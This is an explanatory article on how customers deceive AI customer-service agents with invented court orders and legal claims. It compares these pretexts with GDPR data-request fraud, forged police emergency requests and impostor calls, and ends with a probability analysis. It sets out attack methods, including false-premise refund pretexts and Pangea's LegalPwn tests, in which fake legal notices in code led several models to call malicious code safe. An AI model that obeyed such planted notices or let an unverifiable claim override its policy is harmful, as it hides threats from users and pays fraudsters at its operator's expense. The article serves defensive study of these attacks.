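# Social engineering of AI customer-service agents through invented legal mandates and unverifiable pretexts

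## What a customer-service agent does and what a pretext is

Social engineering means obtaining money, access or information by deceiving whoever controls it, rather than by breaking into a computer system. Fraudsters used it on call-center staff long before companies gave some of that work to AI, and they now use the same deceptions on the AI. In one form, a customer tells a company's AI agent that a court order, a law or a pending lawsuit requires the company to grant a request that its rules forbid, and the agent has no way to check the claim.

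A customer-service agent is a language model that talks to customers and can act on a company's systems, for example by issuing a refund or changing account details. The company gives it a policy, a set of written rules on what it may and may not do. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes an older kind of chatbot, in which a decision tree or a list of keywords triggers preset answers and the customer can usually enter only what the designers foresaw. Some of these chatbots could already move money between a customer's accounts, but a customer could not influence them by telling a story, because they could not process one. A language model accepts any sentence a customer types, which makes it much more useful but also allows customers to lie to it.

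Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, says they can complete tasks such as refunds, password resets and changes to shipping details with no human involved. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank-card agent in live use at the digital bank Nubank, where it handles more support chats than any other Nubank agent in Brazil. It can order a replacement card, and its predecessor had already gained a tool for changing the delivery address on file. In a live comparison, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with its predecessor, and Nubank then opened the new agent to its customers in Brazil. Salesforce reports more modest results at the online retailer Kogan.com, where its agent handles about half of all inquiries but fully answers only about 20% of questions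 with no follow-up contact, up from 6.2% at launch in March 2026.

Refunds are an ordinary part of this work. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives them as one example of what a business might use an agent for. The CMA holds the business responsible if its agent does something illegal. Attackers can also misuse an agent's access to customer accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that vandals defaced prominent Instagram accounts in May 2026 after instructions spread for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords.

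### The $400 refund

Suppose a shopper wants a refund of the $400 they paid an online shop, but the shop's 30-day return period has ended. The shopper also wants the money on a new card, while the shop refunds only to the card used to pay. In the chat, the shopper falsely tells the shop's agent that a court has ordered the refund.

The case is invented, but its parts resemble those in researchers' tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment with an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle upset people, includes a customer who demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, despite a 14-day limit, and threatens to leave bad reviews.

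### From the message to the money

Before any customer writes, developers put the policy into the model's instructions. In Yao and colleagues' set-up, the policy makes up the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation. A working bank needs more than that. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) lists what Nubank's agents receive: instructions on role, limits and tone; step-by-step routines that the bank adapts from its human staff's procedures; model answers for common situations; a description of each tool; and a running record of what the agent has gathered so far. The system assembles all of this for the model at every turn.

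When the shopper's message arrives, the agent looks up the records with a tool call, which is a command to one of the company's systems, such as "show order 123". Customer-service agents often have only 5 to 15 tools, according to Gupta and colleagues. Nubank's first card agent had three main ones, which read the customer's profile, checked on a delivery and reissued a card. In the *τ-bench* shop, the agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postal code, even when the customer volunteers a user ID. For the $400 refund, the order record would show the purchase date, the price and the card used.

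At each turn, the model decides what to do by producing either a message to the customer or a tool call, and no separate component approves or rejects requests. To give a refund in *τ-bench*, the model calls a return tool with the order number, the items and the payment method that will receive the money. The agent must first list these details and get an explicit yes from the customer. This step protects honest customers from mistakes but doesn't protect the shop from a customer who is lying.

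What happens after the agent calls a tool depends on where the company has put its rules. Some rules are built into the software behind the tool. In *τ-bench*, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error, whatever the model concluded from the conversation. Other rules are written only in the policy. Under the imaginary airline's policy, the agent must check whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation because the booking system does not. In the $400 case, suppose that the 30-day limit and the rule about the original card are written only in the policy, and that the refund tool accepts any card number. The only safeguard against an improper refund is then the model's reading of the conversation. After the tool returns its result, the agent replies to the shopper.

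### Policy and customer in one text

The model receives the policy, the shopper's message and the order record as text in a single context, which is the text it works from when writing a reply. Markers show which text came from the company and which from the customer, and developers train models to give the company's text more weight, but this training can fail. David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can set up a database query so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they make no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

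Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness in customer service in an IBM study, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They write that agents tend to treat the policy and the customer's requests as equally important, and that training that rewards helpfulness often makes this worse. They give this diagnosis as the reason for a defense they then try, but they do not measure it directly.

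Strictly separating instructions from data would offer only limited protection against the shopper. An agent cannot serve customers without taking in what they report, such as that a parcel never came or a lamp arrived broken. "A court has ordered this refund" is also a statement about the world, so it would still reach the agent as data.

### Pretexts and legal mandates

A pretext is an invented story or identity that makes a forbidden request look legitimate. Many pretexts fail as soon as the agent checks the record. If a customer claims to have bought something last week but the order record is dated March, the agent can refute the claim. Honest customers also make false claims by mistake. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with 132 customer-service cases, includes 12 in which the customer misremembers a fact and the record contradicts it.

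A claim is unverifiable when the agent can neither confirm nor refute it with the records and tools it has, so a claim that one agent cannot check may be verifiable for an agent with other sources of information. In *τ-bench*, an airline lets economy passengers cancel more than 24 hours after booking only if they have travel insurance and are cancelling for reasons of health or weather, unless the airline itself cancelled the flight. The reservation record shows whether a passenger bought insurance but contains nothing about the passenger's health. When a passenger asks to cancel and claims to be both insured and ill, the agent can therefore check only the insurance.

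Nakash and colleagues built their attacks largely on false premises, which are false claims that would make the policy permit the request if the agent accepted them. Their deceitful passenger might claim to have insurance or say that the airline cancelled the flight. An agent that believes such a claim follows the policy correctly, but on the basis of false information.

An invented legal mandate is a false claim that a law, a court order, a regulator or a lawsuit requires the agent to comply. The claim doesn't have to dispute the facts the policy depends on. The shopper with the $400 order can admit that the 30 days have passed and that the card is new, and still insist that a court order overrides the shop's rules. If the policy has an exception for legal obligations, the claim is also a false premise. In both cases the agent can't verify it, because a court order would be in the files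 of the court or the company's lawyers, not in the order database.

### How this differs from jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are better-known attacks on language models, and they work differently from pretexts. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. A famous one, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The model may then follow that line as if the recruiter had written it. Usage varies, and Nakash and colleagues also count a customer's open attempt to override the agent's instructions as prompt injection.

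The shopper supplies a false fact and leaves the agent to draw the conclusion. The message hides no text and does not tell the agent to forget its rules. The request also doesn't conflict with safety training, since refunds are harmless and the agent pays them routinely. A model with intact safety training and no third-party commands in its context can therefore still pay, because paying looks like the lawful thing to do given the facts it has.

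David C is wary of detecting injections with filters that search for telltale phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly. Such filters work even less well against a pretext, because a customer who really had won a court order might type exactly the same sentence. The "confused deputy", an older idea that David C recommends for thinking about injection, fits pretexts better. A confused deputy is a component that is talked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

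### What the agent can answer

The agent can refuse, which is correct under the policy but could put the shop in breach of the order if the order were real. It can also offer help while refusing. In the *EIBench* refund case, an ordinary model repeated the same policy line at every turn and made the simulated customer angrier. A version with extra training acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a remedy that the policy allowed, which the customer accepted.

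If the agent complies, it sends $400 to a card that the shop has no record of. Researchers who test agents with deceitful customers measure this outcome with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent performs the forbidden action. Nakash and colleagues don't count attempts in which the agent muddles the request and calls the wrong tool, because the agent has done its job badly but the attacker has gained nothing.

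The agent can ask for proof, but a document uploaded to the chat comes from the shopper, and an agent that could not check the claim may be no better able to check the document. Proof is more reliable when it comes from an outside check, meaning confirmation through a channel that the requester does not control, such as the contact details already on file. *PersonaChatBench* has 10 cases in which the agent must confirm the shopper's identity before it acts. That is a sensible step here too, but it only establishes who is asking, not whether any court has ruled.

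The agent can also escalate, which means passing the request to a person or department with the authority and the means to check it. This is a normal part of the job. Escalation is required in 34 of the 132 cases in *PersonaChatBench*, and in another 68 the policy lets the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager. In five cases, the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing, so persistence alone is not a sign of fraud. Nubank's agents hand over to a human when a situation falls outside their routines, they cannot retrieve the data they need, or they have low confidence in their answer. A supposed court order would seem to meet at least the first two conditions.

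Written policies do not always make the choice so easy. The airline agent in *τ-bench* must deny requests that are against the policy, and must transfer a customer to a human only when the request is beyond the scope of its own actions. Under rules like these, the shopper's message falls into both categories, because a late refund to a new card is plainly against the shop's policy and a court order is arguably beyond the agent's scope. The agent has to choose between denying the request and transferring the customer. Companies also have reason to keep transfers down. When Nubank compared versions of its card agent in simulation, it scored them on how often they passed a customer to a human unnecessarily. Alcobaça and colleagues took forward the version with the lowest rate, 16.0% against 22.4% for the starting version. A transfer over a court order would hardly be unnecessary, but the agent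 has to recognize that from a single sentence in a chat.

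## Legal pretexts used against human staff

Clerks, managers and legal departments faced claims like the shopper's court order long before companies used AI agents. Most of the evidence on how they responded comes from court cases and news reports, which record successful frauds far more often than failed ones. One experiment using a European privacy law measured both successes and failures.

### Data requests in another person's name

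The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets residents ask almost any organization for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) examined whether a stranger could use this right to steal someone's data. They invoked a real legal duty and misrepresented only who was making the request.

An organization normally has one month to answer such a request. It may use "all reasonable measures" to verify the requester's identity, but the law barely defines them. The organization may refuse only if the request is excessive or "manifestly unfounded". When it refuses, Britain's privacy regulator expects it to show that the request meets one of these conditions and to remind the requester of the right to complain. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is greater.

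Knerr agreed to act as the victim. Pavur wrote in her name to about 150 organizations, in two waves of 75, from a new email account made to look like hers. In the first wave, Pavur used only her full name, email addresses and phone numbers, which a stranger could find or guess. The second wave added details that organizations had disclosed in the first. Pavur forged no passports or signatures and broke into no email accounts, so the test represents a weak attacker.

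The pair designed the letter to discourage identity checks. It was broad enough to suit any organization and laborious to answer. They included a question about past data breaches to make staff suspect that a lawsuit or complaint was coming. They also offered proof of identity only through a secure online portal, which many smaller companies lack. A company without one could build a portal within the month, insist on email and risk criticism later, or stop asking for proof.

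Slightly more than half of the organizations held data on Knerr. About a quarter of those, roughly 20, sent sensitive information without verifying who had asked. Another 15% asked for proof that the pair thought easy to steal or forge, such as a signed statement. Pavur did not try to forge it, so a less scrupulous attacker would probably have obtained more data. About 40% asked for something a weak attacker could not provide. Another 5% wrongly replied that they had no data on her, and 3% misread the letter and deleted her account without verifying who had sent it.

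The strong checks were mostly simple. Organizations usually asked for an email from the address Knerr had registered with, or a login to her account. Data brokers and physical retailers often had no registered address or account for her, and tended to ask for government identity documents. A few asked for information only the customer should know, such as which shop she had last visited.

Some organizations relaxed their identity checks under mild pressure. A gaming company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue asked for a login, was told the password had been forgotten, and sent the data anyway. A British rail operator demanded a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope instead. Several organizations, including a cybersecurity company, accepted a bank statement with everything blacked out except the name and address.

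Pavur collected more than 60 pieces of personal information, about 15% of which the pair rated highly sensitive. An education company sent Knerr's full Social Security number. A firm that tracks stolen data sent some of her old passwords, which still opened at least ten accounts, including one at an online bank.

Pavur and Knerr explain the disclosures by fear of penalties. An organization worried about fines or its reputation may find it less risky to satisfy a doubtful request than to challenge one that turns out to be genuine. They add that fraudsters usually have to create fear and urgency themselves, whereas here the law supplies a threat and a deadline. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because they did not interview the staff who answered or send a comparison letter without the legal language. Non-profits and companies with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted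 for about 70% of the mishandled requests, while the largest companies did well and the smallest tended to ignore the letter. Pavur and Knerr suggest that mid-size organizations know enough about GDPR to worry about it but have not spent enough on handling it. Inexperience alone could produce the same pattern. Pavur and Knerr also chose the organizations without a rigorous method and used a single victim, so the percentages are rough.

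To counter the fear, Pavur and Knerr proposed that lawmakers assure companies they will not be prosecuted for rejecting a suspicious request in good faith. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on the right of access in January 2022, but practice remained uneven. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy laws, collected estimates of how organizations authenticate these requests. Depending on the study, 10% to 71% of organizations used national identity cards, 15% to 36% used an account login, and only 1% to 5% telephoned the person concerned.

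### Forged emergency requests from the police

Technology companies receive legal demands every day, and the larger ones have departments to review them. Krebs on Security (2022) explained that American police normally need a warrant or a subpoena to learn who owns an account. If someone is in imminent danger, police can instead send an emergency data request, which requires no court document. Criminals broke into police email accounts and used them to send such requests, claiming that people could be hurt or die if the company delayed.

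A fake emergency request differs from an invented court order because the sender claims there is no time to get one. Companies usually have no legal obligation to answer an emergency request and comply as a sign of good faith, according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022). Staff were under pressure to comply because someone might die if they refused.

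Staff could check that a message came from a real police domain, but forged requests sent from real police accounts passed this check. In one case, the chat platform Discord received a forged request about an 18-year-old in Indiana and handed over the internet address history of accounts linked to that person's phone number. Discord told Krebs on Security that it had verified the source and learned only later that an intruder controlled the police account. The employees had followed their procedure, which verified the sending account but gave them no way to find out who was using it.

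Companies would have found it hard to arrange better checks at short notice. The United States has roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions, and Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that no validated list exists of the officers who may make emergency requests. Companies also could not refuse every request. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said police use them in real life-threatening situations every day.

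The practice became widely known in March 2022, when news outlets reported that Apple and Facebook had given user data to hackers posing as police (SFist, 2022). BusinessWorld's *Tech giants duped into giving up clients’ personal data* cited three anonymous sources who said Google, Snap, Twitter and Discord had also handed over data. Criminals used some of the data to harass and sexually extort women and minors. The attack was cheap, with a British teenager advertising forged requests for $100 to $250 each in 2021.

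In July 2021, US senators introduced a bill that would require courts to sign certain orders digitally. The signatures would expose a forged court order but not a fake emergency request, which contains no court order to sign. Stamos, quoted by Android Authority, wanted companies to call the police back before answering a request and to steer officers toward dedicated portals where a hijacked account is easier to detect.

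The forgeries continued. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a November 4 notice to companies, again warned of compromised American and foreign government email addresses. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the FBI had seen more posts on criminal forums about how emergency requests work and more sales of stolen police credentials.

### False identities on the telephone

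Two older American cases took place over the phone, where staff had less time to think. In the first, in 2005 and 2006, the computer company Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out which of its directors was talking to the press, and its investigators obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by posing as them. AT&T later told one of the directors, Tom Perkins, that an impostor had supplied the last four digits of Perkins's Social Security number, which AT&T accepted as sufficient identification, and had then persuaded a customer-service representative to send the records to an unrelated email address.

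The impostor claimed no legal duty and, as far as AT&T's account shows, made no threat. The representative checked those four digits, but an investigator could obtain them as well. The identity check in the *τ-bench* shop also relies on details that an impostor could find.

The affair cost Hewlett-Packard's chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, her position, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California. It also led to the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, signed in January 2007, which made pretexting for phone records punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act had prohibited pretexting for bank customers' information since 1999. The Federal Communications Commission then required representatives to get a password before reading call records to a caller. Without one, the phone company may send the records only to the address on file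 or call back on the number on file. Both alternatives are outside checks that protect the customer even if the representative believes the caller.

In the second case, a man posing as a police officer called restaurants and shops across the United States for about a decade, until 2004, and told managers that one of their employees was a thief. At his direction, managers detained and strip-searched the employees. News organizations later counted about 70 such calls in about 30 states. In April 2004, he called an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and claimed to have her manager on another line. During the call, which lasted more than three hours, an 18-year-old employee was searched and then sexually assaulted.

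The assistant manager could have hung up and called the local police or her manager at any time. The caller's claim that her manager was on the other line made this seem unnecessary, because her manager apparently already knew. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her manager, who had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer. A jury acquitted the man charged as the caller. Another jury awarded the employee about $6 million from McDonald's, which had known of earlier calls to its restaurants and had not adequately warned its staff. A Kentucky appeals court upheld the award in 2009.

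Callers still pose as police, but now mostly to target private individuals. The FBI put losses from impersonation of police and other officials at more than $1.6 billion between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims* (2026). Some callers keep victims on the phone throughout the scam and warn them not to tell family, banks or the real police. The FBI advises people to contact the agency the caller claims to represent using publicly listed details, never those the caller provides.

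### The fake lawyer and the nondisclosure agreement

A recent American indictment describes a fraud in which the legal pretext served mainly to keep employees quiet. The U.S. Department of Justice's November 5 press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), names Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police in Spain and Britain arrested them between June and September 2026, and US requests for their extradition are pending. No court has ruled on the allegations. The indictment refers to artificial intelligence rather than "super intelligence", the press release's term.

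Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies and stole about $129 million. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes the alleged steps. The group looked for accounting employees who could approve large transfers. Posing as the chief executive, it messaged an employee about a confidential deal and sent a nondisclosure agreement to sign. It then used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to an outside lawyer, also an impostor, who explained where to send the money.

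The group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked the lawyer up would probably find a real person at a well-known firm. Like Discord's check of the police domain, this would confirm that the authority existed, but not that the caller was that authority. The lawyer also seemed to offer a second, independent opinion on the deal, although the first caller had arranged the introduction.

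*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a blog post by Brinsa that quotes the indictment, describes a handwritten script that Soall allegedly used when playing the lawyer. In the script, the lawyer justifies secrecy by saying that the company for sale is listed on a stock exchange, and mentions insider trading. If the employee asked whether any colleague had signed the agreement, the lawyer would reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An employee who believed this would think that talking to a colleague meant breaking a legal promise and going behind the chief executive's back.

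In October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment bank authorized a transfer of about $2.85 million on these instructions, but the bank's back office stopped it for reasons the indictment does not explain. A month later a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million in the same way. Employees at both banks believed the story, but the outcomes differed because in New York someone who had not been on the call could still hold the money. The six completed thefts that prosecutors describe individually total about $32 million, and the largest, $11.58 million, was from a British financial technology company.

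### What the pretexts have in common

The five cases share some parts, though few of them have every part.

| Case | Borrowed authority | Urgency | Reason not to consult anyone | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-law requests | A customer's legal right | One month to answer | None | Fines, complaints, a possible lawsuit |
| Emergency data requests | The police | Lives in danger | No time | Blame for a death |
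| Hewlett-Packard | The account holder | None known | None | None known |
| Calls to restaurants | The police and the employee's own manager | A suspect on the premises | The manager supposedly knew already | Defying the police |
| Fake lawyer (alleged) | The chief executive and a law firm | A deal in progress | A nondisclosure agreement | Defying the boss, breaking a legal promise |

Borrowed authority is the only part present in all five cases. The other parts appear when the request is unusual or the sum is large. Phone customers routinely ask for their own records, so the impostor needed only a customer's identity. A stranger who asks a manager to search an employee, or an accountant to wire millions in secret, has to explain why the usual procedure doesn't apply.

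The fake lawyer's script isolates the target, but a legal pretext can also work without isolation. Pavur's letter invited staff to pass it to the company's data protection officer and gave the regulator's telephone number. This did little to weaken the attack, since the officer and the regulator would both have confirmed that the legal right exists. Colleagues and lawyers can expose a false legal claim only if they examine the particular claim and the person making it. A shopper who cites a real consumer law against the 30-day limit benefits in the same way, because anyone who looks up the law will find it.

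All five pretexts also worked on people who had some way to check them. Employees at AT&T and Discord carried out their checks. Several organizations in the privacy experiment asked for proof and then accepted something weaker. The restaurant manager and the accountants could have checked by telephone, but the stories they were told gave them a reason not to.

### Where the comparison with a language model may fail

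AI agents and human staff are most alike in what they can know. The shop's agent cannot tell whether a court has ruled, just as Discord's staff could not tell who was using a police account. Replacing the employee with a model does not provide the missing information. The two are less alike in why they give in.

The clearest difference between human staff and models is fear. An accountant who defies the chief executive may lose a job, and a privacy officer may have to answer for a fine. A model has no salary or career to lose, so an explanation based on those fears cannot be assumed to apply to it. It might still react to a threat of legal action much as a frightened clerk would, because it learned from text written by people and developers then trained it to be helpful. Only experiments on models can show how often this happens. A wrong refusal harms the company equally whether a person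 or a model makes it.

*GDPArrrrr*, Pavur's slides for a conference talk on the experiment, lists four properties of GDPR that an attacker can exploit: fear, pressure, ambiguity and humanity. Pavur used "humanity" to mean that the process is complicated enough to keep people involved. An automated process that released data only after a login would remove that weakness. But an attacker could still try to persuade a language model that reads the letter and decides how to respond.

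A caller who stays on the line for three hours can wear a person down. A model doesn't get tired, but persistence can still sway it, because the customer's messages take up a growing share of the text it works from while the policy stays the same length.

A manager who has once received a call from a false policeman will probably recognize the next one. But unless an agent's context includes earlier conversations, a shopper whose made-up court order failed in the morning can try a better version in the afternoon, and the agent will treat it as new. A company can, however, add a warning to the instructions of every copy of its agent at once, while McDonald's failed to get an adequate warning to its managers in time. Because the copies are alike, a story that works on one is also likely to work on others, whereas organizations responded very differently to Pavur's single letter.

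The chance to ask a colleague may matter most in practice. A maintenance worker's refusal helped end the Kentucky call, and a back office saved the New York bank $2.85 million. A chat between a customer and an agent has no bystander who might object. If the agent can pay a refund with one tool call and nobody reviews it, the agent is already as isolated as the alleged fraudsters tried to make their victims with nondisclosure agreements. Unlike the accountant, an agent with a working escalation route can pass the matter on without embarrassing a boss or breaking a promise of secrecy. Whether it does so depends on its training, its instructions and the company's tolerance for transfers.

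## How an unverifiable legal claim gets past a company rule

An agent that consults nobody has only the customer's word for any legal claim. The shopper with the $400 order might threaten to sue, claim that a court has already ruled, cite a consumer law, mention a regulator's deadline or refer to a compliance rule that doesn't exist. Customers often mix these claims, but a genuine version of each would bind different people and reach the shop in a different way.

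### What a genuine demand would look like

A threat to sue gives a shopper no more right to a refund than they had before, even if they sincerely intend to sue. It also gives no reason to think the shopper would win. A serious threat usually arrives as a letter to the company's head office or lawyers, explaining what happened and what the customer wants. If the customer then sues, the company receives formal court papers and has to respond to them, but it doesn't have to pay unless it loses or settles. In American courts, a credible threat can create an immediate duty to keep relevant records, but not a duty to pay. The shop's agent therefore doesn't need to find out whether the shopper is bluffing, because the refund rule applies the same way in either case.

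A court order creates a duty only for the people it covers. In American federal courts, an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) binds the parties to the case, their staff and lawyers, and anyone acting together with them, once they have notice of it. A judgment for money binds the loser, and a winner who doesn't get paid normally has to ask the court's officers to seize money or property.

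The court would ordinarily have notified the shop of the case before ruling, so the shop should have received papers long before the chat. But businesses sometimes lose or ignore such papers, and a court can then rule without hearing from them. Missing papers therefore make the shopper's claim less likely but don't disprove it. False claims tend to omit details that would help someone find the case, such as the court, the case number and the exact company that lost. A more careful liar will supply these details, but an agent with no access to court records can't check the case number.

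A statutory right differs because it applies even if the business receives no document. Every business it covers must honour it for any customer who meets its conditions, and should already know about it. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, buyers of faulty goods normally have 30 days to return them for a full refund, and more limited remedies after that. People who buy online in Britain or the European Union can usually also cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Neither right helps a shopper who changed their mind after 30 days. Both require the business to refund the original payment method unless the customer agrees to another, so the shopper could not insist on a new card. False claims often cite a real law but leave out its conditions.

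A regulator's deadline binds the company it supervises and usually requires an answer rather than a payment, so a customer who presents one as a deadline for paying is usually misstating it. A British financial firm generally has eight weeks to give a customer its final response to a complaint, and that response can be a rejection. The customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman sends its decision to the firm directly and doesn't rely on the customer to deliver it in a chat. The one-month limit in Pavur and Knerr's letters was likewise a deadline for answering, not for sending data to whoever had written.

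An invented compliance rule imitates the real rules that a shop takes from laws, card networks and its own lawyers. Developers write those real rules into the agent's policy, so if a new law changed how refunds work, the agent should learn of it from new instructions, not from the person asking for the refund. The invented rule usually comes without an issuer or a published text. An agent that can search the web might expose a crude invention by looking for its source, although failing to find an obscure regulation doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

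### Two routes past the rule

A legal claim can defeat the refund rule most directly by taking precedence over it. The shopper argues that a company must obey the law even when it conflicts with company policy, that a court has ordered this refund, and that the agent must therefore pay. The first premise is correct. Many policies include an exception such as "unless required by law", and an agent that rejected the principle would sooner or later lead its company to break the law. The second premise is weak because the agent has only the shopper's word that a court ordered the refund.

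Even a real order would justify the payment only if it was against this company, concerned this purchase, was still in force and unpaid, and required payment to the new card. A lawyer who had the order would check all of this. If the shop's legal department had already mailed a check, an agent that accepted the argument would pay the shopper a second time.

The other route is to accept the policy but lie about the facts, as Nakash and colleagues' deceitful passengers did when they claimed to have insurance. Suppose the policy allows late refunds for products that a safety regulator has recalled, and the shopper claims that the regulator recalled this lamp last week. An agent that believes the claim can grant the refund by applying the policy as written.

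An invented court order can use both routes at once if the policy reads "no refunds after 30 days unless the law requires one".

The two routes need different defenses. A company could instruct its agent that nothing a customer writes can override the policy. This would help against the first route but not the second, because an agent that grants an exception doesn't treat the exception as an override. A company could also tell its agent to ignore every mention of the law, but that would wrong customers whose claims are genuine.

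The exception would work better if it allowed a late refund only when the legal department had put a note on the order record. The agent can check for the note, and the shopper can't write one. Under the original wording, the agent had to decide whether a legal duty existed, which it had no way of knowing.

### Legal claims in the PIAtlas taxonomy

*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey by Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis of the University of Southern California, classifies attacks on language models by how attackers construct them. It counts text that a user types directly as prompt injection if the text leads the model to break the company's instructions, so its taxonomy covers customers' lies as well as hidden commands.

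Damianakis and Psounis hold a request fixed and ask what else in the message an attacker could change to get a model to comply. They find six things: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason to comply, the apparent situation, and the form of the response. Each defines a class of attack, and they divide the six classes into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms.

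A legal claim changes the agent's reason to comply. In this classification, that makes it social engineering, which covers claims in ordinary prose about the speaker or the world. If an attacker instead forged a database result showing that the legal department had approved a refund, the attack would count as structural spoofing, because it changes where the text seems to come from.

No entry in the taxonomy is specifically about court orders, so some of the matches below are approximate.

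| Customer's claim | Closest entries in PIAtlas |
|---|---|
| Threatened lawsuit | Threat of consequences |
| Court order | Authority claim, especially an "official notice" |
| Statutory right | Official notice, which includes legal restrictions |
| Regulator's deadline | Official notice combined with a deadline |
| Invented compliance rule | Official notice, or a business purpose such as compliance |
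| Any of these, used to fit an exception in the policy | False premise |

The two routes also use different techniques. Outranking the policy relies on an authority claim, while fitting the request into the policy relies on a false premise, which Damianakis and Psounis classify under argument and obligation. Under their scheme, a shopper who declares that the 30-day rule doesn't apply this time, without giving a reason, is manipulating the instruction itself, not using social engineering.

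They also used a language model to label 8,663 attack templates and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Social engineering appeared in 29.5% of the 4,663 templates from published test sets and in 67% of the 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the defenses of a simulated email assistant. Two of the published test sets for agents, ASB and InjecAgent, contained no social engineering, so a model's score on them doesn't measure how it would handle an invented court order.

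The competition figure shows what attackers tried rather than what worked, since only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. The labels also identify only techniques, so they don't show how many attackers made legal claims. For this class of attack, *SoK: PIAtlas* suggests training models to resist persuasion and verifying authority outside the prompt.

### Fake legal notices in Pangea's 2025 tests

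An earlier set of tests used legal language more directly. In *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections*, the security company Pangea describes an attack it named LegalPwn. TechTalks covered the attack in July 2025 in *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety in major LLMs*, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested.

Pangea asked 12 models to review a computer program containing a function that would let an outsider control the user's machine. The program also contained a comment with instructions not to mention the function and to call the code safe. With the comment alone, all 12 models reported that the code was malicious. When Pangea put the same instructions inside imitation legal notices, including a copyright warning, a confidentiality notice and a "compliance mandate", several models described the code as safe.

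Adding a system prompt with an instruction to give security warnings had mixed results and made some models worse. A stronger prompt, which put code safety above everything else, stopped all but one of these attacks. Pangea then tried a more elaborate hidden instruction, and ChatGPT 4o followed it even with the stronger prompt. The attacks failed in every test on two Claude models, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Pangea, which sells a product that filters out such attacks, reported that the product caught all of them.

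Pangea tested the comment both alone and with a legal notice, a comparison that Pavur and Knerr's experiment lacked. The same instruction failed without a notice and sometimes succeeded with one. But the notices also ordered the model to hide the notice from the user and carry out the steps that followed. Pangea doesn't report testing those orders in non-legal wording, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the legal language and how much from the extra commands.

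The shopper's claim also differs from Pangea's notices, which were orders to the model placed in code that a user had asked it to examine. A model can resist those orders by treating everything in the code as something to describe, not obey. That defense fails against the shopper, who reports a supposed fact instead of giving an order.

### Why the claim alone is weak evidence

How much an agent should believe a customer who claims to have a court order depends on how many such claims are true. Suppose that 10,000 customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids. Five truthfully say they have a court order, and another 200 falsely say they do. Most of the 200 are lying, and a few have misunderstood a letter. The agent therefore receives 205 claims, and the chance that any one of them is true is 5/205, or about 2.4%.

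Before the customer mentioned a court, the chance of a real order was 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. The claim made a real order almost 50 times more likely, because everyone with an order mentions it, while only about 2% of the others claim to have one (200 of 9,995). The ratio of those two rates, about 50, measures the strength of the evidence. But real orders are so rare that the claim is still very probably false.

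If word spreads and false claims rise to 2,000, about 20% of customers without an order will be claiming one, and the ratio will drop to about 5. The chance that a claim is true will fall to 5/2,005, or about 0.25%, even though the number of genuine orders hasn't changed.

An unverifiable legal claim can get past a company rule because a liar can make it as easily as an honest customer, and neither risks much by doing so. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Evidence is stronger when it is harder for a liar to produce than for an honest person. Suppose 205 customers claim to have a court order and only five do, so each claim has about a 2.4% chance of being true. If the agent asked for a copy of the order, and all five real holders and half of the others could upload something convincing, the chance would rise only to 5/105, or about 4.8%, for those who did. If the agent instead checked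 with the court, and the check confirmed all five real orders and wrongly confirmed one in a thousand false claims, a confirmed claim would be true about 96% of the time.

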